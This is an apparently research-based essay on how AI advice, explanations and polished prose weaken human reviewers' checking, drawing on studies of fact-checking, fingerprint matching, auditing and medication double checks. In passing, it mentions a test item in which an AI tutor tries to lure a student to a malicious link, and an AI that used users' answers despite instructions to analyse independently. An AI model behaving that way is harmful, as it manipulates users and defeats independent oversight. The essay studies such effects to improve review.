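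On a five-point scale, a summary moved people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. People also underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. The participants were shoppers with nothing at stake, not professional reviewers, but the result suggests that a summary does less harm when the reader already knows the evidence, and that reading the evidence afterwards can undo some of the summary's influence.

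People who form an opinion first can still be swayed by advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate on their own and then revised it after seeing an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and its influence was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but it also carries about half of any AI error into the final estimate. An organisation that wants an independent judgment therefore has to record the first estimate as well as the revised one.

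Reviewers who commit to an answer first can also make too little use of good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult an AI from the start of each case or only after writing down their own answers. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the AI was strong on these cases, scoring 87% alone, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence on how order affects catching bad advice.

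The same trial revealed that users can also influence the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it drew on them anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this kind of influence can help or harm. An AI that has seen the user's answer is a poor independent check on it, even if instructed to ignore it.

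### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. A computer search of the FBI's database produced a list of similar prints, and an examiner concluded that one of them, from an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, was a match. A second examiner, who knew this conclusion, verified it, and the head of the unit agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court-appointed expert also matched the print to him. On 19 May, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day.

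The inspector general of the US Department of Justice, which oversees the FBI, investigated the error and published *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). An earlier panel of fingerprint experts had concluded that knowing the first examiner's answer "tainted" the later examinations. The inspector general found too little evidence for that conclusion. The verifier had declined an interview and left no notes, but he had waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints and did not depend on the first examiner for work or promotion. The court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake.

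That last point is stronger evidence against pressure from colleagues than against anchoring. The expert said that eight matching details had shifted his mind towards agreeing with the FBI's identification, so he apparently knew what the FBI had concluded. The head of the unit admitted that his respect for the two examiners had biased him, though he had only reviewed their results, not formally verified them.

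A blinded examiner might have made the same mistake, because the two men's prints were unusually alike. As many as ten details in the Madrid print resembled details in both men's prints. The database search made such a coincidence more likely because it looks through millions of people's prints for the closest matches, which can come from the wrong person. One member of the expert panel had encountered 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in an earlier role, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. These are hard errors of the kind described in the previous section.

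The investigators found that seeing Mayfield's print had distorted the FBI's examination of the blurred Madrid print. The FBI had marked five features in the Madrid print that matched Mayfield's finger but were absent from Daoud's. Examiners had apparently seen these details in Mayfield's clear print and then believed they saw them in the blurred one. Hiding a colleague's verdict would not have prevented this, because it was Mayfield's print that misled them. The FBI now requires examiners to record what they see in the unknown print before they look at any candidate's print.

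### What blinding costs

The FBI also introduced blind verification. Its examiners had previously asked for verification only when they had found a match, so the request itself revealed their answer. One proposal was to mix in decoy prints that did not match, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reports that staff found decoys difficult and time-consuming to prepare. The laboratory instead chose to blind the verifier in cases that rest on a single print, where it considered the risk of error highest. It includes exclusions and inconclusive results, so that receiving a case does not reveal the first conclusion. Supervisors pick a verifier from another team and provide an unmarked photograph. Examiners told the investigators that they could not guess the original result.

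A blinded reader must also repeat the first reader's work. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before consulting the AI took about a minute longer per case, though this could be due to chance. Among those who followed the instructions, the difference was about a minute and a half and less likely to be due to chance. The duplication may be worth the extra time, but hiding the first answer does not by itself make the second reader work hard.

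Blinding also removes useful information. The boxes in the chest X-ray study helped all three radiologists find correctly marked lesions, and a blinded reader would lose that help, along with any written reasons the first reader gave. New readers may also lose a chance to learn, which is why de Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified readers see a colleague's opinion. Blinding is hardly possible when the work is reviewing a report or a program, because the reviewer must read the proposed answer and can be blinded only by attempting the task separately first.

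Finally, independent readers disagree more often, and someone has to resolve those disagreements. In the Scottish data, a pair of readers with moderate agreement sent about 36 more cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with high agreement. The head of the FBI's fingerprint unit told the first inquiry that he had not had to settle a disputed verification since 2001, despite thousands of identifications. By the follow-up inquiry, every examiner interviewed could recall at least a few disagreements. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had worried that one examiner might be "talked into" agreeing with the other, and recommended giving disputed cases to new examiners. The FBI still asks the two examiners to exchange notes and discuss the case first, but it now requires a further blind verification of any identification that comes out of a dispute.

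## What an AI's written reasons do to a reviewer

Breast-screening software can outline a suspicious area, but it does not explain why the area might be cancer. A language model asked whether a statement is true usually gives an answer, cites sources and explains how they support the answer. The second reader may see this explanation under the AI's name, or in a memo where the first reader has paraphrased it. Hiding the AI's verdict then achieves little, because the second reader can still see the argument for it.

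### Verdict, evidence and argument

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI checked the claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. The AI gave the verdict "False", with a certainty of 31%, and cited two documents as evidence. One showed that the claim rested on a misquotation of a passage that said a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years. The AI's argument was a numbered explanation of how the documents contradict the claim.

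An AI's verdict misleads reviewers mainly by anchoring them, and a confidence score can strengthen that effect. In one study, participants followed the AI's advice 63% of the time when its stated certainty was high and 47% of the time when it was low, even though the researchers had made the advice equally accurate at both levels.

Genuine evidence can still mislead if the AI has left out the evidence against its conclusion. (Some AI-written texts also cite sources that do not exist, which the later section on editors and courts covers.) Readers may also judge evidence by its appearance. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated "actual numbers and data" as a sign that a document was reliable.

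When an AI gives written reasons, a reviewer can check whether each step follows from the one before, which is easier than checking the case itself. A fluent model's reasoning usually passes that check, even when it rests on a misreading of a document or leaves out the decisive fact. A reviewer who finds no gap in the reasoning may therefore feel they have reviewed the work without having checked the facts of the case.

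A reviewer's instructions can encourage them to pay more attention to the AI. In a trial run, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and several read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they instead asked whether to use its prediction or do more research, and added a time limit. The next participants paid more attention to the AI. The trial run had only five participants, but many organisations ask reviewers a similar question when they have them approve an AI's output.

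*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a pilot in which four people scored a conference paper on the basis of the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The only one of the four described as having consulted the manuscript worried that the critique might be biased. Four people are too few to establish an effect, but such close agreement is what we would expect if they were all scoring the critique rather than the paper. Relying on the same critique would also make their mistakes more alike, so a second reviewer would be less likely to catch the first one's errors.

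The first reader can also pass the AI's argument on to the second. Someone who accepted an AI's answer without much thought may be unable to defend it, and a colleague's question would reveal that. But if the AI explained its answer, the first reader can repeat its reasons. The second reader then hears them from a trusted colleague and may not know that the colleague never weighed them.

### One AI answer shown in different ways

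In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the parts of an AI's answer separately. They asked people recruited online to check single sentences that Google's Gemini models had written for users. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. For each sentence, the researchers sampled the fact-checker's answer 50 times, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid answers that agreed with it as the fact-checker's confidence.

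Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. An organisation would most want to send a person the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of people working without it was right 71.3% of the time.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then rated low-confidence sentences. One group had no AI help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table gives the main results for the 280 sentences.

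| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
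| Two opposed arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

People who saw both the AI's reasoning and its verdict did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled, so their accuracy on the AI's mistakes must have fallen from 61.5% to around 40%. Warnings in several places in the interface that the AI could mislead them did not prevent the drop.

Search results and quotes alone were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The exact gain is uncertain because the unassisted figures in the table imply a starting accuracy of about 67%. People who saw only the AI's verdict did better when it was right. They scored somewhat lower when it was wrong, and although this loss was not clear, the study does not show that a verdict alone is harmless.

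The result for quotes has an important limit, because Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was. The AI may have found the right passage and misread it, in which case the quotes would help a person reach the correct answer. The study does not show how people respond when the quotes themselves are one-sided.

Practice also changed the results. In a later round with the same pool of people, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. Quotes no longer made a clear difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered overall accuracy. Professional reviewers are probably more like these practised raters than the beginners, and so have less to gain from an AI's reasons.

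### Three measures of over-reliance

Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for following an AI's advice when it is wrong, but they measure it in different ways. Jain and colleagues used a demanding test, checking whether people did worse with the AI's help than without it on cases the AI got wrong. Two later studies found what looks like the same problem but did not show that the AI's help made people do worse on such cases.

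*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions from many fields, including reading comprehension, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Participants saw the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, the researchers compared these participants with people who did not see the answers.

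| The AI's own answer | Questions | Accuracy without the suggestions | Accuracy with the suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The increase on questions the AI got right is unlikely to be due to chance, while the smaller increase on the others could be. Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance. Participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and still did so 61% of the time when it was wrong. In the latter case, those who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time and those who rejected it 28.9%. (Adopters could still be right, presumably because the AI's alternative answer was sometimes correct.)

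Jain and colleagues, however, found no over-reliance on average by their measure, because people who saw the AI's suggestions did no worse on the questions it got wrong than people who did not see them. But there was little accuracy to lose, since fewer than one in five answers to these questions were right without help. Wrong advice does the most harm to someone who would otherwise have found the right answer, as a competent second reader often would.

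Some questions did show that harm. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions from which the 122 came, both suggestions were wrong, most people without them were right, and most people with them were wrong. Some of these 15 were tedious, such as deeply nested logical expressions. On long reading passages, by contrast, people often learned from a suggestion what to look for and could confirm it in the text. Xu and colleagues conclude that a suggestion helps when it makes checking easy. If checking takes as much effort as working out the answer, people are more likely to take the suggestion on trust.

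The sample was small, with 46 people seeing the suggestions. Everyone could search the internet or use other AI tools, so the comparison group may have used AI too.

An AI that writes the reviewer's checklist can also mislead the reviewer by leaving out the question that matters, even if it answers everything on the list correctly. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones and pass a person only those where its confidence was low. For one item, the reviewer had to decide whether an AI tutor was behaving suspiciously. The tutor was trying to get a student to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening, but GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none about the tutor. In the low-confidence subset, this method got every question about suspicious behaviour wrong.

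Warren, Shklovski and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong advice. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims. One group saw explanations of the AI's verdict, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two evidence documents with a click.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
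|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in acceptance could be due to chance, but the difference in reading is large. Participants read explanations in place of some of the evidence, but the explanations did not clearly make them more gullible. Explanations also helped some participants, one of whom wrote, "I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Spotting errors required comparing the explanation with the documents, but the people who trusted the AI most tended to rely less on the documents.

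The study had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice made anyone's judgment worse. Its documents were also unusually easy to reach. In earlier studies cited by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. An explanation may do more harm when opening the evidence takes more than a click.

### When reasons helped reviewers

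The strongest evidence in favour of showing an AI's reasons comes from court work on default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who have not responded to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for them in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that checks seven legal requirements. It marks each one "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites passages from the case file. The software searches for each quote in the original documents and discards any it cannot find.

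The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and at most ten minutes per case. Across the seven requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average, and they took 26% less time. Average accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant.

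These students saw a verdict, quotes and reasoning together, the combination that misled people in the DeepMind experiments. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost to its wrong advice. They still relied on it too much at times, accepting wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. They must also have rejected some correct advice, because otherwise, having caught most of the assistant's mistakes, they would have outperformed it by more.

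The paper's rates for the five requirements that had defects in at least some cases allow a rough count of how many errors a reader catches. Total accuracy is not the best measure of this.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound items wrongly rejected | About 130 | About 70 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. The students also found eight more defects, but six of them concerned a single requirement, and Worledge and colleagues caution that there were too few defects to draw firm conclusions.

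Reasons probably helped here and not in the DeepMind experiments mainly because the AI was right more often. At about 60% accuracy, the gain from its correct answers and the loss from its mistakes cancelled out. At 93%, the gain from showing the reasons would far outweigh the loss. It may also have helped that the law students could check a quoted date or amount against the page it came from, which is much easier than searching 55 pages for it. This fits Xu and colleagues' explanation, and the largest time savings came on requirements that involved searching through documents.

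The benefit that Worledge and colleagues measured may be smaller for a second reader. If the first reader has already used the AI, most of its correct advice is already in the work. Seeing the same reasons can save the second reader time and prevent some false alarms, but it cannot add correct advice that the first reader has already taken. Where the AI and the first reader are both wrong, the reasons support the mistake and can still mislead the second reader.

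### Arguing both sides

In the DeepMind experiments, showing people arguments for both sides removed the harm of the full output but also its benefit. They did about as well as people with no AI help, whether the AI was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may simply have ignored both arguments. If so, showing neither argument would have protected them just as well and taken less of their time.

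*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three randomised experiments that found a similar trade-off. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's recommendation, people followed the AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected its correct advice more often. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, they sometimes avoided wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. People probably ask for a second opinion when they already have doubts, so this option may do little to catch a mistake that looks convincing.

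The order of suggestions also matters. Participants in the study by Xu and colleagues seemed to anchor on the first of two suggestions and discount the second, sometimes when it was correct. An opposing case in the last paragraph of a memo may therefore have little influence.

A balanced list of points is also different from an opposing case. In *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) gave auditors a case based on a real company that had experienced fraud. Some had to justify their assessment by listing important positive and negative evidence for each part of the task. These auditors were more confident in the company's safeguards against fraud than auditors who wrote other kinds of memo. A company can have many good controls and still suffer fraud, so an even-handed list may be mostly reassuring. A more useful opposing case would give the strongest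 single reason to think the answer is wrong.

### From taking advice to reviewing a colleague

The main experiments so far tested people who received an AI's advice directly. None had a second person review what a colleague had produced with that advice. The wider literature is also limited in whom it tested. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice only when it is right, and 20 of them used novices. Attempts to improve people's choices helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

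Two experiments come closer to a second reading. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* describes one in which the software company Atlassian asked 903 office workers to review a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to the IT department. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use a new help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests. Some reviewers saw a rough draft and others saw a version that an AI had tidied up.

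Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to notice one flaw and 15% less likely to notice the other. They spent 62% more time on the review, so rushing does not explain the missed flaws. They were also more likely to think the author had worked hard and the draft was nearly final. Marking the polished version "Early Draft" and asking for feedback restored their willingness to criticise. Atlassian says the label almost entirely removed the effect of polish, but gives no separate figures for the flaws reviewers then caught. Managers and workers over 45 noticed the flaws about equally often with or without polish.

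This is company research on one short proposal, but unlike in the advice experiments, the AI gave the reviewer no verdict or recommendation. Better prose alone seems to have made a colleague's mistakes harder to notice, which suggests that hiding an AI's verdict would not remove all of the AI's influence.

The other experiment varied only who had supposedly produced the work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave 1,261 managers in finance and human resources five documents with built-in errors. The managers were told that the documents came from an AI tool they had used, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across the whole sample, these labels made no clear difference. Among the 23% of managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational charts, the "AI employee" label reduced the share of errors caught by 7 percentage points, or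 16%, compared with the "AI tool" label. These managers also asked for another review more often.

The result for this subgroup comes from a preliminary draft and needs confirmation. The lack of an average effect gives little reason to expect reviewers to check more carefully just because they know an AI did the work. In the Strasbourg mammography study, disclosure did lead second readers to correct more errors, but they had also received a summary of the AI's common failures.

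*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, on how AI help for reviewers affects area chairs, who read the reviews and recommend whether to accept each paper. Some papers and reviewers were randomly assigned to a policy that banned AI or to one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Where the policy allowed AI, reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 27.0% and 26.5%. The experiment did not measure errors caught, and the comparison understates any effect of AI use because 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway. Still, the result suggests that limited AI help with the wording need not change the final decision.

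Research on auditing, where senior staff review the work of junior staff, shows that written reasons influence reviewers even without AI. Agoglia and colleagues found that the type of memo an auditor wrote affected both that auditor's judgments and the reviewer's. A later study, reported in Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases*, tested whether reviewers could discount the judgment of a colleague who had admitted a personal bias. The reviewers did not simply adopt the colleague's recommendation, but the bias still impaired their own judgment. Warning reviewers that a colleague relied on an AI may likewise not be enough to protect their judgment.

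Some findings from the advice experiments apply to second readers better than others. The general pattern probably carries over, because a second reader who receives the same argument is also tempted to judge the argument instead of the case. The sizes of the measured effects do not carry over. A second reader's task is to find fault, which should help, but the argument has already convinced a colleague and now has that colleague's support. The advantage of showing evidence seems the most likely to carry over, since a source has the same content whoever passes it on.

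### What belongs in the reviewer's file

These findings suggest putting the sources at the front of the file, with the relevant passages marked and the full documents linked. The AI should not be the only one choosing the passages, because the reviewer would then miss anything it left out. The reviewer also needs the question as originally worded, and should answer it instead of deciding whether to approve the AI's answer.

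The verdict and any confidence score can stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded a provisional answer (see the section on hiding the first answer). The reviewer can then ask to see the AI's argument, which can still help them find something they overlooked. If they change their answer, they should name the passage in the sources that persuaded them, because this makes it harder to adopt an argument just because it reads well.

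When the argument is itself the work, as in a legal brief or a research report, the reviewer has to read it, but can first use the sources to answer one or two of its central questions. Labeling the work "Early Draft" takes almost no effort and may make it easier to criticize. Code changes raise the same difficulty, since the reviewer learns from the accompanying description what the code is supposed to do before reading the code.

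An opposing case is worth adding when a missed error would have serious consequences. It should state the best reason to think the work is wrong and point to the passage that supports it, and the reviewer should see it before or beside the AI's argument. The experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that an opposing case will also lead reviewers to reject more sound work, so the organisation needs someone with the time and skill to settle the additional disputes. No experiment described here has tested the whole arrangement on second readers. An organisation could test it by giving half of its reviewers the usual file and half the new one, with the same errors planted in both.

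## How shared responsibility and rare errors reduce effort

Reviewers can still check badly when the file puts the sources first and hides the AI's verdict. They know that a colleague has already checked the same work, and they soon learn that nearly everything they review is sound. Each gives them a reason to look less carefully or to want more evidence before objecting.

Social loafing is the drop in a person's effort when others share responsibility for the same task. For example, people pull less hard on a rope in a team than alone. The drop tends to be larger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is known to be good, and when one person's work duplicates another's. A second reading of AI-assisted work can easily meet all three conditions.

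### Two people watching one machine

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes experiments with a simple flight simulator. In one, 80 students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge or a point on the route needed a response, but it failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

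The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more events. This is only a correlation, based on a questionnaire the students filled in afterwards. If it reflects a real effect, people can share responsibility with a machine much as they do with a colleague, and the user of an AI may already be relying on it before a second reader is involved.

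Skitka then added a second person. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs, all using the automated aid. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons and the co-pilot helped to watch while also doing multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count. Skitka did not measure how hard each person looked, so it is unclear whether the co-pilots loafed, were distracted by the arithmetic, or noticed problems and did not speak up.

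The same experiment tested some simple remedies. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no clear difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to the instructions on the screen. Students who learned about both kinds of mistake beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training). None of these remedies reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

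Later experiments measured effort directly. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to watch an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. They could check each diagnosis by clicking to see the raw data. Half believed that a partner was watching the same system and that only the team's result would count.

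Of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked an average of 112, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, pairs checked 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked. With so few pairs, the difference between 125 and 112 could be due to chance. Over the 48-minute task, people working alone gradually checked slightly more, and people with partners slightly less.

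In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Other participants, who expected feedback on their own performance, checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person. Expecting feedback was enough to have this effect, since none arrived until the work was over.

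The earlier example with easy and hard errors shows how a pair of readers can lose its whole advantage over a single reader. In that example, each reader caught 80% of the errors, and 13% got past both. Suppose that sharing the work makes each reader catch a quarter fewer easy errors and a quarter fewer hard ones. Then 21% get past both, slightly more than the 20% that get past a single reader who makes a full effort. If only the second reader makes less effort, 15% get past both, so the second reading still reduces the number of missed errors.

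### When one check follows another

In the monitoring experiments, both people watched at the same time, but most reviewers work after the first reader has finished. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in two experiments published in 2022, which *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises. Participants again did three tasks at once. One was checking the quality of chemicals, which they did either alone or as the first or second of two checkers.

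When the second checker could not see the first checker's results, neither of them put in less effort than someone working alone. When the second checker could see the results, and the first checker was nearly always right, the second checked much less and missed more defects. Second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the tasks for which they alone were responsible. First checkers kept up their effort, perhaps because they knew that someone would see their results. Pairs in both experiments still checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone.

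In these experiments, knowing that a colleague was also checking therefore did not reduce the second checker's effort unless they could also see how good the colleague was. Older studies that Cymek describes are consistent with this. In a laboratory study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In a study of inspecting copper parts for flaws, some second inspectors were told that their colleague was very experienced. Being told this made no difference, probably because they could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws.

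Reviewers can reasonably check a partner's work less carefully when the partner has a good record, as long as that record predicts how well the partner will handle the next item. The record is a poor predictor when an AI handles routine cases well but gets an unusual one wrong.

Cymek's 2024 experiments used a task closer to breast screening, and participants had nothing else to do at the same time. About 60 people in each experiment searched grainy, blurred images for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. Only a small window around the mouse pointer was sharp, so the software could record where and how long each person looked. One image in ten contained a target, and a coloured frame warned people when they were taking too long.

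In one experiment, partners never saw each other's marks. In the other, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from the first inspector. Cymek had scripted the marks so that every target in the first 240 images had one and none in the last 80 did.

| | Targets found, marks hidden | Targets found in the last 80 images, marks shown earlier | Seconds per image, marks shown | False alarms, marks shown |
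|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 40% | 36% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 71% | 67% | 16.0 | 4.3 |

With the marks hidden, no one reduced their effort, and the partners' misses were close to independent. Second inspectors missed 54% of all targets and about 58% of the targets that first inspectors had missed. One likely reason for this near-independence is that every target was the same letter, so none was much harder to find than the rest. Errors in real work vary far more in difficulty, so reviewers' misses will overlap more.

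With the marks shown, second inspectors spent clearly less time on each image than first inspectors. But their times did not differ clearly from those of people working alone, so Cymek does not count this as social loafing. First inspectors may instead have worked a little harder because a colleague would see their marks. The pair's 67% calls for some caution because Cymek combined the results of people who never worked together. In a real pair, the second inspector would have seen the first inspector's actual marks, which covered fewer than half of the targets.

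Cymek suggests that workload explains why second checkers slackened so much in 2022 and so little in 2024. When other tasks compete for attention, a check that someone else has already done is easy to cut. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the explanation is plausible for any reviewer who has their own work waiting, as software reviewers usually do.

Having a robot inspect first had a subtler effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected and marked. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards but missed 5 of the 24 on the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, missing about 15%, while those working after the robot found 3.3, missing about 34%.

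Yet the two groups spent the same time searching and covered the same area, and both said they had worked hard. The researchers think the students who followed the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. Logging how long reviewers spend on each item would not have revealed this difference. The experiment was small, with only five defects that students could miss. It also cannot separate the effect of shared responsibility from that of anchoring, because only the students who followed the robot saw any marks.

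### Double checks of medication

In many hospitals, a second nurse checks the drug, the dose and the patient before a medicine is given. The check is independent if each nurse does it separately. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses prepared medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair used both single checking and independent double checking.

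| | Errors caught, single check | Errors caught, independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The double check helped, but it caught less than the 89% of errors expected if each nurse had checked as well as they did alone and missed errors independently. Double checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

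Only the experienced nurses benefited. The fall among early-career nurses could be due to chance, but they clearly gained nothing. They caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and they seem to have relaxed because somebody would check after them. First checkers in Cymek's experiments kept up their effort, so the difference may come from the people or the relationship between them. For instance, a junior nurse may expect a colleague to know better.

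If an organisation adds a second reader to AI-assisted work, the person using the AI may pass on more of its mistakes. Counting only what the second reader catches would then exaggerate the benefit of the review, because the user would have caught some of those errors without a second reader.

How often a double check catches an error also depends on the kind of error. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested emergency and critical-care nurses in a simulated case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, a guide from a patient-safety organisation, nurses caught the wrong vial 54% of the time with a single check and every time with a double check. They caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight 9% of the time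 with a single check and 33% with a double check. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label but has to redo the calculation to spot a wrong dose, so two nurses who both skip the calculation will miss the error.

Both of these gains are larger than two independent single checks would produce. Perhaps the formal procedure made nurses carry out steps they would have skipped alone. ECRI also lists an experiment in which nurses doing a second check used a checklist to catch medicines meant for another patient. They caught 15% of these errors when the checklist did not mention the patient's identity, and 80% when it told them to verify it. In Skitka's simulator, the word "Verify" alone had no effect. Telling checkers exactly what to compare seems to work much better than telling them to be careful.

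Evidence from real wards is weaker. *Double checking the administration of medicines*, a review of research up to 2010, found only one randomised trial in a clinical setting, in which double checking reduced errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies of varying quality. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, that review concluded there was insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. Of the review's three good studies, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks.

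Two nurses can sign for a double check without both having checked. Observers have found that nurses do between about half and nearly all of the double checks their hospitals require. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague make the checks harder to do. Even when a check is completed, one nurse may tell the other what to confirm. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks mainly where the risk is high, and giving nurses the time and staff to do them. The experiments on AI advice by Lu and colleagues, described earlier, give some support for being selective, since a second opinion worked best when people could choose when to ask for it.

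### Why people miss rare errors

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of nurses on children's wards, describes the second check there as "performative at best". One nurse said of a familiar dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The nurse will usually be correct, which makes it so hard to keep checking.

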